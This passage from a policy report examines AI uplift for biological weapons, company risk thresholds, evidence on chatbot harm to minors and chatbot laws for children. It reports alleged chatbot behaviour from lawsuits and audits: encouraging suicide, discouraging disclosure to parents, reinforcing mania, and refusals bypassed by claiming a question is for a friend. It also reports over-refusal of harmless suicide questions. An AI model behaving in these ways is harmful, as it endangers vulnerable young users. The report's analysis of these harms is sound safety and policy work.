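- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant.
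- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.
- A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the counterpart of a confidence interval in their statistical method) of 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers devised the pooled analysis after the trial, and they tested many outcomes, so a single significant result among the most diligent participants is weak evidence. Still, nearly all of these results are in the same direction, and the trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help in a laboratory.

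In the participants' chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which may explain why their help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped.

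Less reassuringly, more than half of the internet group grew the cells, although the researchers had expected beginners to find this hard without a mentor. If novices can learn more from the internet than experts assumed, AI provides less uplift, but the danger that existed before AI is larger.

The trial was also easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project.

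### How both findings can be right

An attacker needs more than knowledge. As an illustration, if someone has a 50% chance of getting through planning and a 10% chance at each of acquisition, production and delivery, the chance of getting through all four is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. Even a model that made planning certain to succeed would only double that, to 1 in 1,000. Raising just the chance of success in production from 10% to 50% would multiply the overall chance by five. A model can therefore score high on tests of planning while increasing the danger only slightly.

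Anterola and colleagues use a similar chain of stages but warn that treating each stage as a single obstacle makes an attack look less likely to succeed than it is, because an attacker may have several routes through acquisition or delivery. They also cite researchers who doubt that hands-on skill is as strong a barrier as biosecurity experts have assumed. Some developers are connecting AI to smart glasses and laboratory robots, which could weaken that barrier further.

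The other part of the explanation is that novice users may not know what to ask, whereas written tests usually consist of precise questions from experts. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Anthropic's testers noticed that users of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge its recommendations often caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

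The trial found that the models of mid-2025 did not reliably turn beginners into capable laboratory workers, and it is much better evidence on this question than any written test. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only for the last two weeks. Opus 4 scored about 35% on the virology test, compared with 58% for Mythos 5.1. Newer models may make fewer of the errors with sequences and materials that held participants back, but they can't improve anyone's manual skill. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

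The trial also provides no evidence about people with more skill. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." That can be true even though undergraduates in the trial struggled to assemble DNA. Uplift to trained people may also matter more for public safety, because they are closer to being able to carry out an attack.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a very large increase in the chance of a catastrophe, but much smaller than the uplift itself.

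A law could not sensibly require a trial like this before every release. Participants finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced most of the models it covered. METR observes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. Regulators would have to rely on quicker tests most of the time and use occasional laboratory trials to check whether those tests are still predictive.

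### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written biological thresholds into their safety frameworks. These thresholds could have legal force in California, where SB 53 makes a developer's published commitments enforceable. The table takes Anthropic's wording from the Mythos 5.1 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) and the other companies' wording from a July 2026 comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

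| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with potential for catastrophic harm |
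| OpenAI | High: compared with the tools of 2021, the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: the model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | None published |

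The lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but none of them could serve as a yes-or-no test. The definitions do not put numbers on "significantly," "meaningful" or "severe," or specify which evaluation would show that a model had crossed the threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 developers, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

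Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, was vaguely worded in April 2026. It covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave significant help of this kind. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. The new definition, in the Mythos 5.1 card, requires the model to substitute for scarce experts, which is harder to meet. This may well describe the danger better, but a regulator cannot rely on a limit that a company can rewrite as its models approach it.

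The companies often decide without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach its lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) treats both Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

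The company also judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, partly because it rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company restricts the next version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organizations because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The public can use the same underlying model, with more safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

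"Treated as High as a precaution" means that the developer had not found the danger but could not rule it out. A lawmaker who wants a yes-or-no trigger must first decide how to treat inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 would not satisfy a trigger that requires proof that a model gives novices meaningful help. But if the trigger applies unless the developer can show that the model gives no such help, GPT-5 would meet it, as would many of the leading models released since.

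Copying the companies' labels directly into a statute would be a mistake. Currently, developers add safeguards to a model with the lower label, but the public can still use it. A law that blocked every model with this label would take Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 off the market. It would also give developers a strong reason to stop applying the label when they are unsure whether a model needs it.

### Biological design models

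The trials and company thresholds mainly concern general-purpose language models. Biological design models learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of text, and they predict how molecules behave or propose new ones. The most famous, AlphaFold2, predicts the structure of proteins. These tools are valuable in medicine, but they could also affect the properties of a pathogen, whereas chatbots mostly make information easier to get. Using a design tool well presumably takes training, so the uplift would go first to people who already know some biology.

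Specialized models can also be small. In some runs of one Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 had to train its own protein model on a single processor within 24 hours, then use it to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Such a processor can perform around 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a day, about a millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the scope rules of the American laws. A small prediction tool like this is not itself dangerous. The most powerful design models need far more computation, but a scope rule based on computation would probably not cover most of them, and the FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models in any case.

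The boundary between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. Using reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 made better predictions in that test than a simple application of ESM-2, an established protein model. General models can also operate specialized ones. Anterola and colleagues describe the Virtual Lab, a project in which AI used several design tools to produce 92 antibody fragments against the virus that causes Covid-19, all of which researchers validated in experiments. Testing the language model or the design tools separately would have understated what they could do together, so before a release, evaluators should give a general model the specialized tools that a capable attacker could connect to it.

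## Mental-health harm to minors and what the studies have found

Families have sued over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and testers posing as children in crisis have recorded many bad answers. But Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no studies that followed young people over time to see whether talking to chatbots changes their risk of suicide. The main studies that measure chatbots' effects on users were done with adults.

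### Five kinds of harm

"Mental-health harm" covers at least five different things, and a measure that works for one can miss the others.

| Harm | What a chatbot might do | What researchers could measure | How fast it develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourage it, give dangerous information or miss signs of a crisis | Unsafe answers in tests; attempts, hospital visits and deaths | Within one conversation or over months |
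| Worsening of an existing illness | Agree with a delusion or cheer on a manic plan | Answers that reinforce symptoms; patients' symptom scores and hospital admissions | Days to months |
| Emotional dependence | Act as a friend or partner whom the user feels unable to do without | Questionnaires about needing the chatbot and distress at losing it | Weeks to months |
| Eating disorders | Help with extreme dieting or praise weight loss | Unsafe answers in tests; scores on eating-disorder questionnaires | Within one conversation or over months |
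| Sexualized exchanges | Take part in sexual or romantic roleplay with a child | How often the product goes along with it | Within one conversation |

Sexualized exchanges are the easiest of the five to write into a rule. Few people would ask for proof of later injury before objecting to a chatbot that engages in sexual roleplay with a 13-year-old, so a tester only has to show that the product does it. Emotional dependence is the hardest because there is no agreed score at which attachment to a chatbot becomes an injury. Researchers can measure dependence with a questionnaire, but teenagers also get strongly attached to friends, bands and games.

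The last column matters for a trigger because evidence of acute failures and slow effects becomes available at different times. An acute failure is a bad answer when the answer matters, such as a reply that helps a suicidal teenager make a plan. Testers can look for acute failures before release by simulating the conversation. A slow effect may occur without any objectionable message. For example, a chatbot could send a lonely child thousands of friendly replies while the child gradually stops seeing friends. To detect that, researchers have to follow the child over time.

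Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots gave more unsafe answers as a conversation went on, so a test that stops after one reply could miss the problem. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a 2026 review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which users deteriorated after using chatbots for periods ranging from less than 48 hours to months. Adolescents made up a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. But journalists are more likely to report a child's death than an adult's milder episode, so these cases cannot show how much greater the risk to adolescents is.

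### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense, sexualized relationship. According to Zuromski and colleagues, he had talked to a chatbot for months, and it discussed suicide with him at length but did not encourage him to speak to his family or a professional.

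In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, ruling only that they could amount to a legal wrong if she proved them. WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that the company reached a mediated settlement with the family, so she never had to prove them. The settlement compensates the family but does not establish whether the chatbot caused the death.

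In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Zuromski and colleagues recount these allegations as fact, but a trial would also have to consider the rest of his conversations with ChatGPT and other parts of his life.

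More suits have followed. In June 2026, a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Some plaintiffs are adults. One, a man with bipolar disorder, says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*), which is an example of the second harm in the table.

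The chat logs in these cases preserve exactly what the user and the chatbot wrote, whereas most suicides leave no record of the conversations that came before. If the logs are authentic, they can prove that a product failed badly at least once, but not how often it fails, since lawyers choose the worst cases, or what would have happened to the same teenager without the product.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (Egypt Independent, 2026) describes a wave of claims against the company, but the company also had serious trouble making money (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the product was, but it does show a weakness in relying on lawsuits to protect children. An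 American company in this kind of bankruptcy can usually keep operating while the court pauses most suits against it, and families who are still suing may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left.

### How many young people use chatbots for support

Two-thirds of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot, according to a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Most of that use is presumably unrelated to mental health. In November 2026, Gallup published a study with Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person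 friendship, so the typical young user has someone else to talk to.

The best American figures on chatbot use for mental health come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. In November 2025, they asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever turned to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

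- 19.2% had done so, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier.
- Of those, 42.8% did it at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily.
- 91.7% found the advice helpful, although most of them chose "somewhat" over "very."
- 63.3% had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

About two-fifths of the population this survey represents is 18 or older. Among respondents under 18, roughly 16% (unweighted) had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice. That is still a lot of children, and because users often keep this secret, parents and doctors would often be unable to report any problem.

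Estimates of this kind depend heavily on definitions. Common Sense Media had earlier reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions, more than double Gallup's figure. The two surveys covered different populations and probably defined companionship differently. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same research group, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The share counted as mental-health conversations was 0.21% when the definition required a real person asking for help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when it included any conversation that touched on mental health.

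A law that imposed duties on chatbots with "substantial" mental-health use would therefore have to define that use carefully. Otherwise a company could report the first figure and its critics the second, and both would be right. McBain and colleagues suggest reporting three groups separately: crises, requests for clinical help, and ordinary emotional conversations.

### What OpenAI's 0.15% figure measures

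In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI reported a user base of more than one billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rate has not changed, the number is now at least 1.5 million.

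OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people appear in more than one group.

The suicide figure is alarming, but it only estimates how many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, and many of them would have had those thoughts anyway. To estimate harm, a regulator would need to know how often ChatGPT answered these people badly and how often a bad answer changed what they did. OpenAI said its latest update cut undesirable answers by about 65%, but it did not publish the share that remained in real conversations.

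The count is also uncertain. OpenAI says such conversations are so rare that a system for detecting them has to tolerate some false positives. With 800 million users, a detector that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag 800,000 people. A detector can also miss people, because a user may hint at suicide without saying anything explicit. The figure covers users of all ages and does not count minors separately.

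Exposure is still useful information because over a million people a week are in this situation, so even a small failure rate would affect many of them. If ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

### How chatbots answer teenagers in crisis

Researchers can pose as minors to measure chatbots' bad answers without putting a child at risk. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) had one researcher play a teenager with 25 popular chatbots, in three situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two pediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. Companion chatbots did far worse than general assistants such as ChatGPT.

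| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate answer | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognized that the user needed more help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Only nine of the 25 services had any process for checking age, even one as basic as asking for a date of birth. Only eight of the 15 companion services had a policy on sexual content. The study is small, with one conversation per chatbot in each situation, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. Brewster and colleagues did not test why companions did worse. Zuromski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the companions' design, because a product built for emotional connection has to interrupt that connection to send the user elsewhere.

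Several other audits found that chatbots responded poorly to indirect language, which teenagers often use to talk about suicide. In one that Zuromski and colleagues describe, researchers posed as a girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity," and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. In another, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. When it refused, the testers could often get an answer by saying the question was for a friend or a school presentation, an excuse that a teenager with no technical skill could easily think of.

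Chatbots can also be too cautious. Some refuse to answer harmless factual questions about suicide, and in one study only 4% of their answers to suicide-related questions contained any evidence-based prevention content. A threshold that counted only dangerous answers would give developers a reason to make their chatbots refuse all such questions, which may leave a distressed teenager without an answer.

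These results are quickly becoming outdated. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published a much larger evaluation. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the answers for 14 behaviors that clinical experts helped define. The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They still struggled when the request looked like a practical task, such as creative writing that might be about the user's own suicide.

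Transluce also compared models in consumer apps with the same models accessed directly by software developers. Apart from banners listing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. For acute failures in general assistants, the model's own training, and not just the app around it, seems to matter a great deal, so testing the model before release can be informative. This does not carry over to the companion services in the study by Brewster and colleagues, because their instructions steer a model toward different behavior.

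The most relevant test for minors is of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI launched in August 2026 and applies to the accounts of users it believes to be 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's research arm had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts that summer, and it repeated the prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in total. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the new mode reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms.

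The institute also found problems with the product's other protections. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, but none of the parent accounts received an alert. The product sent alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13.

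OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). That could be a fair objection to the alert tests, because a system that looks for patterns over time may treat a new account differently. The objection seems weaker for referrals missed within a conversation. The institute takes funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it rates, but says it has full editorial control.

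These findings are compatible with Transluce's, because a chatbot that almost never encourages suicide can still fail to suggest help in one case out of four. Whether the product passed would depend largely on which of these two failures a law measured.

Referrals are a questionable measure. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, a crisis service, so they had no obvious reason to play down the value of referrals. If teenagers respond the same way, a company could raise its score from 75% to 100% without helping many of them.

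Eating disorders have received less attention. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a December 2025 study, examined answers to invented teenagers who asked about eating, weight and appearance. The chatbots often advised them to talk to a parent or professional. One chatbot treated a question about going on a diet as one about getting healthy, although a teenager may want to diet for other reasons. That kind of answer is sensible for most people but risky for someone with an eating disorder, and it is hard to separate the two cases with a test that scores single answers.

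### What long use does

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on prolonged use. A team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults, whose average age was about 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

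On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of a chatbot's effect, because the study had no group that went without one, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both. Participants assigned to personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot.

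In the most quoted result, participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so something else may have made the heavy users both lonelier and more talkative. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more.

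The trial also provides little evidence about the kind of use that worries parents. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, while many of the cases reported in the media involved several hours a day. None of the participants was a child, and more than 70% had never used a companion chatbot.

Shorter and longer studies of chatbots and loneliness seem to disagree. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants felt less lonely right after each daily session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, possibly because daily check-ins from researchers felt caring. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review published by an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than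 2,000 adults. Those who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, and those who were lonelier went on to use chatbots more.

Both results could be true. A chatbot might relieve loneliness for an evening and still leave someone lonelier after a year, if using it replaced time with friends. Teenagers could be more vulnerable to this than adults because they are still learning how to make friends, or less vulnerable because school puts them among other people every day, and studies of adults can't show which is true.

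### Separating cause from coincidence

Gallup's finding that young people who treat AI as a friend are lonelier has at least three possible explanations. Chatbots may make them lonely, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as bullying or depression, may cause both. The second explanation is plausible because young people who are already struggling are more likely to use chatbots for support. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% overall.

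Coincidence alone would also produce many cases in which a teenager dies by suicide and the parents find chatbot conversations on the teenager's phone. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide, and a later survey in which 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot. If the two were unrelated, about 13% of teenagers would still have done both, and some of them would die by suicide.

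The number of suicidal teenagers who used a chatbot, however large, is not evidence that chatbots cause harm. But in some of the lawsuits, the alleged replies were so bad that they probably made things worse.

Some teenagers may also benefit from chatbots. Nine in ten users in McBain and colleagues' survey found the advice helpful, though the researchers caution that people may rate a chatbot highly because it flatters them. About four in ten American teenagers with major depression receive no treatment, so the alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. *Debate*, a July 2026 article on conversational AI and young people's mental health, argues that redirecting every distressed adolescent to a crisis line or therapist may fail those who can't get therapy on their own. It also warns that alerts to parents could discourage teenagers from confiding in anyone. Anyone drafting a restriction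 that keeps minors away from chatbots would need to weigh these losses too.

Randomly assigning some children to use a companion chatbot for a year would be the cleanest test of whether it causes harm, but no ethics board should approve that if the researchers suspect the harm is serious. Researchers could instead recruit teenagers who already use one heavily and ask a random half to stop or cut back for several months. If the chatbot was making them lonely, the half that cut back should improve relative to the others. If lonely teenagers seek out chatbots, cutting back should make little difference or make them feel worse. Companies could also randomize features, for example by giving only some young users a daily time limit, to find out which parts of the product cause harm. A regulator would need to know that to choose between a safeguard and a ban.

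OpenAI may have missed a chance to measure the effects of its new protections for teenagers. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so for a while some teenagers had the protections and others did not. If the order was effectively random, comparing the two groups would have been almost as good as a randomized experiment.

Trials like these can measure loneliness, dependence and perhaps self-harm, but they cannot realistically measure deaths. If one teenager in 10,000 died by suicide each year and chatbots raised that risk by 10%, a one-year trial would need around 16 million teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of statistical significance. A legal standard that required this kind of proof would never be met, even if a product was causing deaths.

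A better way to study deaths is to start with young people who died by suicide or survived an attempt, match each with similar young people who did not attempt it, and compare how they had used chatbots in the months before. Matching would have to account for earlier depression and self-harm, since these make both chatbot use and suicide more likely. Researchers would also need the conversations, to distinguish a teenager whom a chatbot had talked out of an attempt several times from one whom it had encouraged. The companies have those records, but families usually have only what is left on the phone.

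## Laws that restrict chatbots for minors

Lawmakers are acting before long-term studies are available. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts more than 120 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year, and other governments have written their own rules. Almost all of these measures regulate a product by limiting what a chatbot may do with children or whether children may use it. None of the measures below forbids a developer from releasing a model's weights. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 Italian order come closest to limiting a release, because they can make a chatbot unavailable to adults too.

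### California's two bills of 2025

On October 13, 2025, Governor Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed a stricter one. The bill he signed, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), lets companies offer these chatbots to children. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs." The definition depends on what the product can do, regardless of how the company markets it, so it probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. The bill exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice-controlled speakers.

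SB 243 prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Injured users can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The knowledge requirement weakens the duties toward minors, because an operator that never asks about age will know of few minors.

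The vetoed bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited making a companion chatbot available to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) lists six:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
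- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or safety;
- putting engagement ahead of the safeguards against the other five.

Read literally, the "foreseeably capable" test would have excluded every general-purpose chatbot, because it covers any listed failure a chatbot can produce, however rarely. The word "foreseeably" excludes failures that nobody could anticipate, but researchers have already published examples of most failures on the list. Because language models vary their answers, testing can suggest that a failure is rare but can't rule it out. If a company ran 3,000 test conversations and saw no failure, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 1,000, which would still allow almost 1,000 failures a year across a million similar conversations.

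Newsom made this objection more broadly in his veto message, warning that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors." A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that an operator could be liable for weight-loss tips, for example, even if the user had never mentioned an eating disorder. This is a fair criticism of that item on the list.

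The coalition also argued that nobody can separate a chatbot from its underlying model, so the bill would break technology that adults use. This argument was weaker, because ChatGPT for Teens shows that a company can change what children get without changing the adult product.

Supporters answered that amendments had narrowed the bill to the most harmful behaviors. But a shorter list would not have solved the problem while the test was still whether a chatbot was capable of those behaviors. A workable version would have needed to set a maximum failure rate in a specified test, at least for behaviors that testers can count, such as sexual roleplay. Testers would struggle to count how often a chatbot put validation ahead of accuracy, because they would have to decide what was accurate in every conversation.

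### Adam's Law

California's next attempt, SB 1119, had broader support. OpenAI had proposed its own ballot measure on children and AI before joining forces with Common Sense Media in January 2026, and it backed the new bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI.

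From July 1, 2027, the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in California, and to take reasonable measures against any risk it finds. This condition on release is procedural, because the law does not set a level of remaining risk at which the operator must hold the product back, and no official has to approve the assessment.

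The harms to assess include "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child." The reasonable child is a legal standard, roughly an imaginary typical child, so harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer may not count. A separate clause partly fills this gap by requiring reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm or disordered eating.

That clause covers one of 14 behaviors that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. The others include simulating romantic interest in a child, excessive flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. "Reasonable measures" is a much easier standard to meet than "not foreseeably capable," because an operator can comply even if its chatbot sometimes does these things.

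By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications. Sessions end after an hour, and the daily limit is two hours. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

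Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. The maximum under SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, is $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, which could presumably keep a chatbot away from children until its operator complied.

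The law has some large gaps:

- Operators must have independent audits from 2029, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Few companies that specialize in companions are likely to earn that much, although companions did far worse than general assistants in the tests by Brewster and colleagues.
- Most of the duties apply only to operators that admit children. A company can avoid the risk assessment, the audits and the time limits by barring minors. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 because it might lead to a ban, but Adam's Law makes a ban the cheapest option for any company that earns little from teenagers.
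- The law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without giving a date for the deletion, while most of the replacements start on July 1, 2027. California laws usually take effect on January 1, so children may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now. The suicide protocol for all users remains.

### The GUARD Act and its rivals

The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which would ban AI companions for minors. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The committee reported it to the full Senate on May 11.

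The committee changed the bill's trigger. The original text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would have made it an offense to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it posed a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. That might have applied to a developer before release, based on risk alone. The new text applies only to someone who makes a chatbot "publicly available," and the chatbot must actually engage minors in such conduct or expose them to sexually explicit material. A parallel offense covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per offense.

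These changes moved the bill further from limiting the release of models. A developer that licenses its model to a companion app would probably not be liable for the app. Someone who publishes open weights might not be liable either, because the bill defines a chatbot as an online service or software application, and a file of weights is arguably neither.

The committee also narrowed the age checks from all chatbots to AI companions, but its definition of a companion may undo much of that change. The definition includes a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user." If a 16-year-old told ChatGPT about a breakup and got a sympathetic answer, ChatGPT might qualify. A cautious company would then have to exclude minors from its general assistant or make it respond coldly to distress. Civil-liberties and privacy groups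 have criticized the bill's language as overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

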